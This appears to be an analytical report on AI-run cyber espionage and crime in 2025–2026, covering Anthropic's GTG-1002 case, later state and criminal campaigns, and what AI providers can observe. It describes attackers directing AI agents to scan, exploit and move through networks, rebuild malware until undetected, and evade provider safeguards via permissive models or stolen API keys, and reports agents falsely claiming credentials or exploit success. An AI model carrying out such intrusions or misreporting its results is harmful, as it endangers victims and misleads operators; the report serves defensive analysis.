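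Infrastructure is likely to lag longest. The power, water and health organisations that joined Glasswing in June could find flaws quickly, but operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a fix, and some equipment will never receive one. Until operators replace that equipment, their best protection is to isolate it and practise running it by hand.

These differences affect how much of a four-to-seven-month lead a state could use. Against a well-run technology firm, it could exploit a flaw only until the firm installed the fix, perhaps within weeks. Flaws in old infrastructure could remain unpatched for years, so the state could use its whole lead.

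## Espionage campaigns in which AI did most of the work

Spies are well placed to exploit slow patching, because they choose their targets in advance and can wait for an opening. Since September 2025, several groups with suspected ties to governments have let AI agents carry out most of an intrusion. The evidence comes from AI companies that caught hackers using their models, from security firms that found the hackers' files online, and from Taiwan, whose government agencies came under attack in July 2026. These cases show how far AI's hacking skill translates into access to real networks, which tests in simulated networks can't show.

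### GTG-1002, stage by stage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffold that lets a model run commands and use tools. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002, attributed it to the Chinese state and described the campaign two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had built a system in which one copy of Claude divided an attack into tasks and other copies carried them out.

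| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the organisations and started the system | Almost nothing |
| Reconnaissance | Gave general direction | Listed the services and login systems of several targets at once |
| Finding a way in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) | Scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, and got in (1–4 hours) |
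| Moving through the network | Reviewed stolen login details and approved their use on sensitive systems | Collected login details, tried them on other machines and mapped what each one opened |
| Taking data | Approved what to copy (5–20 minutes) | Searched databases, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by intelligence value (2–6 hours) |
| Handover | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams | Kept detailed notes throughout, so that work could stop and resume |

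The times come from two examples in Anthropic's account. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second, far faster than a person could type. It does not define a unit of tactical work, but as a rough check, people accounted for between 1 and 14 per cent of the working time in the two examples. They also had to choose the targets and build the system. The estimate is therefore plausible as a measure of labour, but it is a poor measure of control because people still decided whom to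 attack, when to use a stolen password and what to take.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A wrong password is easy to catch because it fails at the first login, but a false claim that a document is secret could mislead an analyst for much longer.

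### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubted that the campaign was as new or as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. According to CyberScoop, researchers pointed out that it still required significant human work. The group also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which hackers had automated with scripts for years. Its own code mostly connected these tools to Claude.

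Critics also faulted Anthropic's evidence because its account listed no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attacker used and digital fingerprints of its malware. Investigators usually publish these so that others can search their own records for the same intruder. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, lists this one and says the group has a "likely China nexus", but its entry relies on Anthropic's account.

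Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. It sells Claude to defenders, and it argued in the same document that the abilities the hackers misused make Claude crucial for defence. But the disclosure embarrassed the company, since a foreign group had used its product to break into other firms. A document written purely as advertising would probably have left out the findings that Claude invented.

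The attackers did use ordinary tools, but that does not contradict Anthropic's main claim, which was that AI did most of the work. Automating known techniques gives attackers no new way into systems, but it lets them attack many more. The objections about proof and commercial interest were harder to answer until other investigators found similar cases.

### Russian and Chinese operators in 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved distillation, used the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

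Anthropic describes GTG-20006 as a Russian espionage group and considers its findings consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

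Many of the group's intrusions succeeded. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

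The group used AI at every stage, although people still chose each target. Its handling of malware is the most relevant to defence. Many security products detect malware by matching files against known examples, so attackers used to need time to write a replacement once a program was detected. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", attackers can now replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. However, rebuilding a file does not hide what the intruder does next, and the NCSC had found earlier in the year that AI attackers were noisy.

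GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to send malware to guests, especially people connected with Ukraine. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described this method, which it called CaptiveCrunch, in a July 2026 report. Microsoft's report is outside evidence for Anthropic's description of the method, but it does not show how much of the work AI did.

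The other espionage case, GTG-10007, involved Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, China. Two were computing undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The team targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took student data from an education-technology company, and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also reached a retailer's live systems.

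The team also ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Its agents took apart the software of network appliances, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the product, even while team members were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At that rate, it would produce about 150 a year, whereas Google counted 90 zero-days used in attacks worldwide in 2025. Many of the 150 would probably turn out to be false or useless, but the team's own laboratory tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

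The link between the Changsha team and the Chinese state is uncertain. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military and government web pages, and Anthropic thinks the choice of material matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. But Anthropic names no agency, and the operators did all their hands-on hacking against victims in China. That would fit students or contractors building tools to sell at least as well as it fits a foreign intelligence service.

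### Evidence from outside the AI companies

According to NDTV, the Taiwanese security research firm TeamT5 found that groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks. The published claim doesn't include a starting figure, time period or counting method, so it is difficult to check.

Even if the doubling is right, it is a smaller increase than the estimate for GTG-1002 might suggest. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work in each operation, the same staff could in principle run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many operations. At the 80 to 90 per cent estimated for GTG-1002, that would be five to ten times as many, whereas a doubling would mean that AI did half the work. The groups TeamT5 describes may delegate less than GTG-1002 did, or they may spend the time they save on checking results and reading what they steal.

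Official Taiwanese figures show a much smaller rise. Blanchard and Satter of Reuters report that Chinese cyberattacks on the island's key infrastructure increased by 6 per cent in 2025, to an average of 2.63 million a day. A count that high must consist mostly of automated probes. A hundred extra break-ins a day would not visibly change it, so both figures can be correct.

TeamT5's more detailed evidence consists of scripts and logs it obtained from hackers. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek's models to write exploits, and one called Teleboyi used them to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably also DeepSeek's. The hackers liked these models because they were cheap and fairly capable and rarely refused requests. TeamT5 had seen no attack with the stronger Kimi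 K3, which it thought was too expensive for the hackers. Another group, Slime22, preferred an American tool, Claude Code, and used it to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network that it had already entered.

Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found two further campaigns because the operators had left their files open to anyone on the internet. It described the first in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (July 2026). One server held 2,431 files, including logs from 8 to 12 June, attack notes in Chinese and data from victims. The operators had scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries.

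The operators broke into far fewer targets. Hunt.io confirmed intrusions into a Thai government system, from which they took employees' identity numbers, and into an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints. The operators also broke into two Taiwanese companies and extracted administrators' account data from a large payment platform. In the United States, Hunt.io found only scans and unfinished copies of local government websites.

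DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning in this campaign, and Claude Code carried out the model's decisions. Claude Code can run with another company's model, so its presence in a hacker's files does not prove that an Anthropic model did the hacking. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found from logs that another attacker used DeepSeek for the attack and Claude Code only to test connections.

Hunt.io's second case, in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), involved a system that could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Its targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party, but the confirmed break-ins were all in mainland China. The operator took 822 account records and some health documents from a district government in Beijing, and also got into an AI platform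 for education and a university's campus-card system.

In the logs, one agent falsely reported that an exploit had worked, and nobody caught the error. The exploit failed in more than 27 later tests, but the system kept assigning work that assumed it had succeeded. Claude's false claims had slowed GTG-1002's operators a year earlier, and in this case a similar error passed from one agent to the next.

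Hunt.io sells security services and benefits from publicity, but it has no AI model to promote. It published internet addresses and file fingerprints that other investigators can check, and Anthropic's 2026 account includes indicators for several of its cases. The sceptics' objections about proof and commercial interest are therefore much weaker as reasons to doubt reports of AI-run intrusions in general. They still apply to GTG-1002, since none of the later findings confirms who its members were or which organisations they broke into.

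Larger security companies report the same trend in less detail. In Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026), Robert McArdle, the company's director of cybercrime research, describes state hackers who have an AI agent do reconnaissance and move through networks for them. Google reported in September that Chinese state-linked hackers were running AI models on networks they had broken into, to automate the intrusion and avoid detection. Their targets were academic, medical and military organisations in North America, according to the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026). That summary, which an AI system wrote, does not give the number of victims or name the models.

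### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI agents had broken into government systems in Taiwan. The first-hand account comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that found the attackers' archive of 1,395 files online. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, up to eight agents worked in parallel for four days at the start of July. They ranked possible routes into the network, and when a route failed, another agent searched the internet for an alternative. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

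The attackers then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Inc. Russia points out that Dream gives no evidence that the agents got into any of them, although some reports implied further break-ins.

The agents ran on Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs that let a language model carry out long tasks. Dream could not determine which model the agents used. All the confirmed break-ins relied on familiar kinds of security mistakes. According to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), these included passwords based on employee numbers, test systems exposed to the internet and a service that did not check whether login tokens were genuine. The agents also searched for unknown flaws, but there is no sign that they successfully used one.

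Experts dispute Dream's description of the attack as autonomous from end to end. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called it "near-autonomous" in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, because people chose the targets, set the goals and built the system. Denis Kuvshinov of the Russian firm Positive Technologies suggested a useful test: whether anyone made decisions after the agents started, such as which flaw to use or which server to enter next. The published evidence does not establish whether anyone did.

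Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed only part of this account. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that the ministry's investigation found the attacks came from overseas and combined conventional hacking with agents such as OpenClaw. The ministry also said that the affected agencies had "handled" the incident. It may have been describing a different attack, because the AI Incident Database's entry on *Hermes Agent* dates Dream's case to 1–4 July, while AInauten's *Taiwan says it was hit by ‘abnormal’ AI-assisted cyber-attack* reports that the attack the ministry described began on 20 July.

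### Speed, scale and access

The table covers the cases with enough detail to compare. "Access" means entry that the attackers could not have gained without AI.

| Actor | Model | Targets | Confirmed success | What AI added | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | About 30 companies and government agencies | A handful of intrusions | Speed, scale | Chinese state, on Anthropic's evidence alone |
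| GTG-20006 | Claude | Over 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least 8 organisations, drone software, 300,000 identity records | Speed, scale, faster replacement of detected malware | Russian state, fairly firm |
| GTG-10007 | Claude | About 50 organisations | Data from an education company and a government agency, entry to a retailer | Speed, scale, possibly access | Chinese operators, fairly firm; state link weak |
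| Grimfengxi, Huapi, Teleboyi | DeepSeek (probably, for Huapi) | Include a Taiwanese company's email | None published | Speed, scale | Chinese state, on TeamT5's evidence |
| Slime22 | Claude | A Taiwanese technology company | Movement through its network | Speed | State link unclear |
| Hunt.io's first case | DeepSeek, run through Claude Code | Governments, manufacturers and payment firms | Thai and Afghan government systems, two Taiwanese companies, payment platform data | Speed, scale | Probably based in China; no group named |
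| Hunt.io's second case | Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek | Government, party and education systems in Asia | A Beijing district government, an education platform, a university system | Speed, scale | Chinese speaker; no known state link |
| Attackers of Taiwan's government | Unknown | Government systems, a nuclear agency, energy companies | 85 accounts, over 2,500 personnel records | Speed, scale | Probable link to China; no group named |

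None of these cases clearly shows AI breaking into a system that a skilled human team could not have. The group in Hunt.io's first case used known attacks on badly written web applications, and the operator in its second used eight publicly catalogued flaws, some of them years old. Anthropic found that the operations in its 2026 account all relied on familiar methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched devices. AI mostly let a few people try these methods on many targets at once.

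The Changsha team comes closest to an exception. Two undergraduates and their colleagues would normally have struggled to find new flaws in a major security product. They tried exploits against several governments' appliances, but Anthropic does not report that any succeeded. For a state that already employs expert hackers, such research would save labour more than add a new ability.

Speed and scale can still matter a great deal to a spy agency. With AI, an agency that could watch ten ministries may be able to watch thirty, and it can sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen mail that its analysts would never have time to read. But how much AI an operation uses is a poor indicator of how much harm it does. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it investigated, including criminal cases.

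Most of the attributions are weaker than the headlines suggest. Those for the attack on Taiwan's government and Hunt.io's cases depend heavily on notes in Chinese, which hackers can write without working for the Chinese state. Investigators also used to treat technical skill as a sign of state involvement. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that this no longer works, because a lone activist with AI can now run a campaign that once needed a skilled team. Targets and long-term habits are better evidence. GTG-20006 has the firmest attribution because its language, methods and interest in Ukrainian drones all support the same conclusion.

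The public record probably overrepresents careless operators. Hunt.io and Dream found their cases because hackers had left files exposed, and Anthropic can see only operators who use its service. A disciplined agency that runs a strong model on its own computers could avoid both kinds of detection. A government may therefore have used a Mythos-class model for espionage, even though no such case is known.

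## How quickly criminals adopted the same tools

Criminals leave a fuller record than spies of how fast AI hacking tools spread, because an extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft, whereas investigators may never catch a spy who uses AI carefully. The record matters because no state has exclusive use of an AI hacking ability if gangs can soon do the same things with AI as state hackers.

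### First documented uses

Criminals first used AI to write malware and lures, the messages that trick people into opening a file or giving away a password. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out, the security company Check Point described forum posts in which criminals shared malware they had written with it. That July, another company, SlashNext, described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that Iranian and North Korean state hackers had used AI to draft phishing messages. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that an Iranian group had used ChatGPT to help develop malware for Android phones.

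The first documented intrusions run largely by AI were also criminal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a data thief who, in about a month, used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000. The thief threatened to publish the stolen files rather than locking the victims out of them.

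Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, in September, a month or two after this operation. The thief seems to have delegated more to Claude than GTG-1002 did. GTG-1002's operators approved what to copy, while the thief let Claude decide which data to take and how to threaten the victim. A criminal can tolerate some bad decisions by Claude if other victims pay.

The first known zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI came to light in May 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based system administration tool, though they still needed a valid password. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped them find and exploit the flaw, because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity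 score. These clues are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw. But the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which models are better at spotting than fuzzers are, so it is more plausible that AI helped find it.

Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a fix. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered it. The closest equivalent work by a possible state group is that of the Changsha team, GTG-10007, which had confirmed several new flaws in its own laboratory by the time Anthropic described it in September.

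| Use of AI | State groups | Criminals | Criminals came first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing lures | February 2024 | July 2023 | 7 months |
| Writing malware | October 2024 | January 2023 | 21 months |
| Running an intrusion | November 2025 | August 2025 | 3 months |
| Finding a zero-day | September 2026 (state link weak) | May 2026 | 4 months |

The table dates each use by when it was published, but the use may have begun before anyone detected it. Criminals advertise on forums that security companies read, while spies try to stay hidden, so criminals may appear first in the table even where states started earlier.

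Whether states or criminals came first also depends on definitions. In February 2024, Microsoft described an Iranian group that wanted help with code to avoid detection. If that counts as writing malware, the criminals' lead shrinks from 21 months to 13. In August 2025, Anthropic also described a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases, mainly to get advice and write tools. If that counts as running an intrusion, the state group was probably first by more than half a year. The record is too thin to establish who led, but it contains no sign that criminals adopt AI years after states do.

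### The ShinyHunters affiliates

By 2026, the method used by the August 2025 data thief had spread to ShinyHunters, an established but loose criminal network known for stealing large datasets and threatening to publish them. In its September 2026 account, Anthropic describes several groups of Claude users that it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates.

One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for access keys that developers had left inside. These keys, and others from the code-sharing site GitHub, let the affiliate into most of the organisations they are confirmed to have breached. Another affiliate broke into a company that hosts software for others and took the data of about 200 of its customers. This affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password, from over 40 organisations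 in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

The affiliates moved quickly once inside. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One victim, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Another was an airline whose compromised systems held tens of millions of passenger records.

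Google's investigators found a similar pace in another attack. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and launched a group of AI agents from there. The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in under six hours and stole thousands of passwords and keys belonging to other organisations. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's internet addresses.

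### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Individual cases are weak evidence of how most attackers use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

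Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 per cent) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI lets unskilled people attempt technical work that used to be beyond them. But the number of techniques doesn't measure how well someone used them. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

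The sample covers only people who used Claude and whom Anthropic caught, and Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify, so it is far from random. The 6.5 per cent figure doesn't measure how good Claude is at moving through networks, because an attacker who never gets in has no reason to ask for help with that. The study does not separate criminals from state groups, so its results describe both.

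Better detection could explain much of the rise in risk. Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, though they also saw more users asking for help inside live networks. Suppose 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half-year, and Anthropic at first catches a tenth of each group. A third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If a new detector catches a quarter of the higher-risk attackers and a tenth of the others, that share rises to 56 per cent, even though the attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

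Anthropic built a new detector at about the time the second half of the study started, in September 2025. After the data thefts it described in August, it began developing the detector for that type of operation.

### One operator and 460 targets

In a case from mid-2026, an AI agent's results can be compared with its owner's. Unit 42 obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who called himself a security researcher and attacked whatever he found exposed. He sent instructions by phone message to an agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. Between them, they tried to exploit more than 460 targets.

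The logs of one session, on 7 May, show the agent at work.

1. It chose a recently published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and downloaded an exploit that someone else had written.
2. It found 84 Langflow systems on the internet. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the exploit.
3. It judged Langflow a poor target, compared ten types of product and picked n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which had about 25,000 exposed systems in China.
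4. It took a sample of about 100 of these, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and the forms it found required a login.
5. It scanned more than 50 other systems and found no usable form. The log ends there.

The agent did not break into anything in this session, and Unit 42 confirmed no full compromise from the autonomous work. The man had more success with his own attacks, using ordinary scripts and published flaws to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers. He also returned to a Malaysian government target over several days, adjusting the exploit and hiding his address. His 14 confirmed successes are about 3 per cent of the 460 known targets, but he had deleted a list of others before Unit 42 saw the files.

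Unit 42 nevertheless considers the agent a serious threat, because it did in minutes what would have taken a person hundreds of hours, and only the targets' settings stopped it. The agent did save time, but checking settings is a large part of an attacker's job. When its owner asked it to share some files, the agent also opened his entire home folder to the internet, which is how Unit 42 got the evidence.

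This was one session with a fairly cheap model, and other agents did better within months. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By November, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google was describing activity aimed at French websites in which a system analysed and exploited flaws without a human.

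### What speeds adoption and what slows it

Google considers the price of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers for criminals, Help Net Security reports. Cheaper models are lowering that barrier. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW says that mid-priced models used to get lost in long tasks, but can now overtake a frontier model because users can afford to run them for longer. XBOW's evidence comes from its own tests, not from criminal cases.

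Criminals can also steal API keys, the secret codes that connect a company's programs to AI services, and use them to run models at the company's expense and under its name. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It already held keys stolen from an earlier victim and wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to gain that access failed.

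Developers' safeguards have mostly steered criminals towards weaker or more permissive models. The hacker in Zhuhai had also set up OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its service had refused his forbidden requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to him. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led him to DeepSeek. These safeguards became less effective once criminals could download GLM-5.3, which was both strong and permissive.

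Many criminals have little reason to look for better methods because the old ones still pay. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen login details, and a gang that can buy a working password has little need for a zero-day. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in November that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

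The weaknesses of current AI agents also matter less to a criminal than to a spy. Agents are noisy, but a thief who needs only a few hours can leave before anyone reacts, and will contact the victim afterwards anyway. Agents also fail often. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, a criminal who attacks 500 companies can expect ten victims, while a spy who needs one particular ministry has a 2 per cent chance. Criminals could therefore profit from AI agents before the agents were reliable enough for most espionage.

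### Whether AI has closed the skill gap

In its September account, Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Its best example is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist used Claude to build an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. On another target, the activist tampered with the backups so that restoring them would also restore the intruder's access.

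Cases like this show what some individuals can do, but not how many can do it. If the gap had closed for most criminals, there should be many more serious attacks and, unless defences improved equally fast, larger losses.

The evidence from ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, is mixed. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware groups received about $820 million in 2025, slightly less than in 2024 and well below the peak of more than $1.2 billion in 2023. The number of victims the groups claimed rose by about half over the same year, though gangs exaggerate these claims. More victims and lower payments would be consistent with AI helping less capable criminals attack smaller organisations. But the same pattern could result from the police breaking up some of the largest gangs in 2024, which scattered their members into smaller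 groups, and from more victims refusing to pay.

Total losses are a poorer test because most of the money is lost to deception. Victims reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Investment fraud and business email fraud, in which someone poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, made up more than half of the total. AI can write convincing messages for both, but neither requires the skills of a state hacker.

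Criminals are known to have let AI run intrusions since mid-2025, so neither set of figures covers a full year of this activity. The totals for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. AI has reduced the number of people needed to attack many poorly protected organisations, and criminals benefited from this about as early as states did. None of the documented criminal cases involved a network as well defended as a military command's. A state trying to break into a military network can combine AI with undisclosed vulnerabilities, recruited insiders and years of work on that one target. Few criminals have the means or motive to do the same.

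## What state hackers reveal by using a rival's AI service

When Chinese or Russian spies use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, they send their requests to an American company, which can watch their operation and pass what it learns to the victims or the US government. A country therefore benefits when foreign hackers use its AI services, even if it never attacks anyone itself. How much it benefits depends on whether the hackers need those services.

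### What the provider can see

Each time an AI agent runs a command, the hackers' software sends the result back to the model so that it can choose the next step. A closed model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider receives the results as well as the requests. If an agent sorts a stolen mailbox by intelligence value, the provider receives the stolen messages too.

A spy agency's requests to an AI service can reveal what it wants to know before it attacks anyone. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a China-based group, Temp.HEX, that used Gemini to compile information on individuals in Pakistan, so Google learned whom the group was interested in.

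The timing of requests is also informative. A rate of several per second points to a machine, as it did with GTG-1002, and regular working hours suggest a time zone. The Russian security company Kaspersky used a similar clue when it investigated a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers mostly restarted their control server during business hours in a time zone that includes China, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

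Email addresses, payment methods and internet addresses can link several accounts to one person, and conversations may add personal details. Anthropic knew the online handle of one of GTG-20006's Russian operators, and knew that the Changsha team member looking for a hacking job had previously interned at another security company. An investigator with only a victim's logs would rarely learn such things.

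But a provider may not notice the evidence it has. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside researchers. Account details can also point to the wrong person, because work done with a stolen API key appears to come from the key's owner. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often Anthropic would catch a group like GTG-1002. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) points out that the company did not explain how it detected the campaign or linked it to China.

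### What the provider can do

A provider can ban the accounts, watch for the users to return, warn victims, and share what it knows with governments and other companies. Anthropic did all four in the ShinyHunters case. It also uses what it learns to improve its safeguards.

These responses can conflict. A ban stops the work on that service, but the hackers then know they have been noticed and can take their tools and stolen passwords to another model. If the provider keeps watching, it may learn of more targets, but some of those targets may lose data in the meantime. An intelligence agency might accept that loss to learn more about a rival, but a company has less reason to, since its product would be helping to cause the damage.

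### Control of a shared hub

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new users join where most others already are. A state with authority over a hub that its rivals also use can collect information about everyone who passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut rivals off (the chokepoint effect). The state needs legal or physical control of the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that control.

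Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union barred SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, which shut them out of most international payments.

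On the internet, the United States mainly used the panopticon effect. Under the PRISM programme, it could compel American technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It seldom cut anyone off, partly because it had few legal means to make the companies do so and partly because it thought an open internet served its interests.

AI services meet the theory's first requirement, since the leading closed models belong to companies under American jurisdiction. The licence requirement of June 2026 also showed that the American government can cut users off. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days.

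The panopticon effect is harder to assess because the public does not know how far American agencies compel AI companies to hand over foreign users' records, as they did with other technology companies under PRISM. Without such compulsion, the government sees only what a company notices and chooses to report. Anthropic, for example, says that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

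The theory fits AI least well in how much users depend on the hub. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, and would have no use for a better system without members, whereas a hacker doesn't care which model other hackers use. Only quality, price and convenience keep the hacker with one provider. Farrell and Newman similarly exclude the oil market from their theory because it has too many sellers for anyone to control. AI lies between SWIFT and oil, since a few American companies sell the best models but rivals offer substitutes that are roughly four to seven months behind. The American advantage is therefore likely to last only as long as the American lead in models.

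AI companies also find it harder than SWIFT does to exclude users, because a blocked user can sign up under another name, which an Iranian bank cut off from SWIFT could not do. Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese laboratories had sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

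Farrell and Newman expect that once a rival has used a network against a state, that state will leave it or build its own. They cite China's push to make its own chips after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. AI companies may prompt states to leave sooner by publishing reports on the state hackers they catch, whereas the US Treasury kept its use of SWIFT secret for years. Those reports help defenders, but they show every other intelligence agency what an American provider can see.

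### Three ways to run a model

A state hacking team can rent an American model, rent a Chinese one or run an open-weight model itself.

| Arrangement | Who sees the activity | Who can stop it | What the hackers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-hosted service | The provider, and the US government if the provider shares or the law compels it | The provider, or the US government through the provider | Secrecy, and any help that the safeguards refuse |
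| Chinese-hosted service | The provider, and the Chinese state if it asks | The provider or the Chinese state | About four to seven months of capability, and secrecy from China |
| Open-weight model on the hackers' own machines | Nobody outside the team, unless its files leak | Nobody at the model's developer; only someone who can seize or disable the machines | About the same capability, plus whatever their own computers cannot run |

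In all three cases, the target may still notice the intrusion on its own network.

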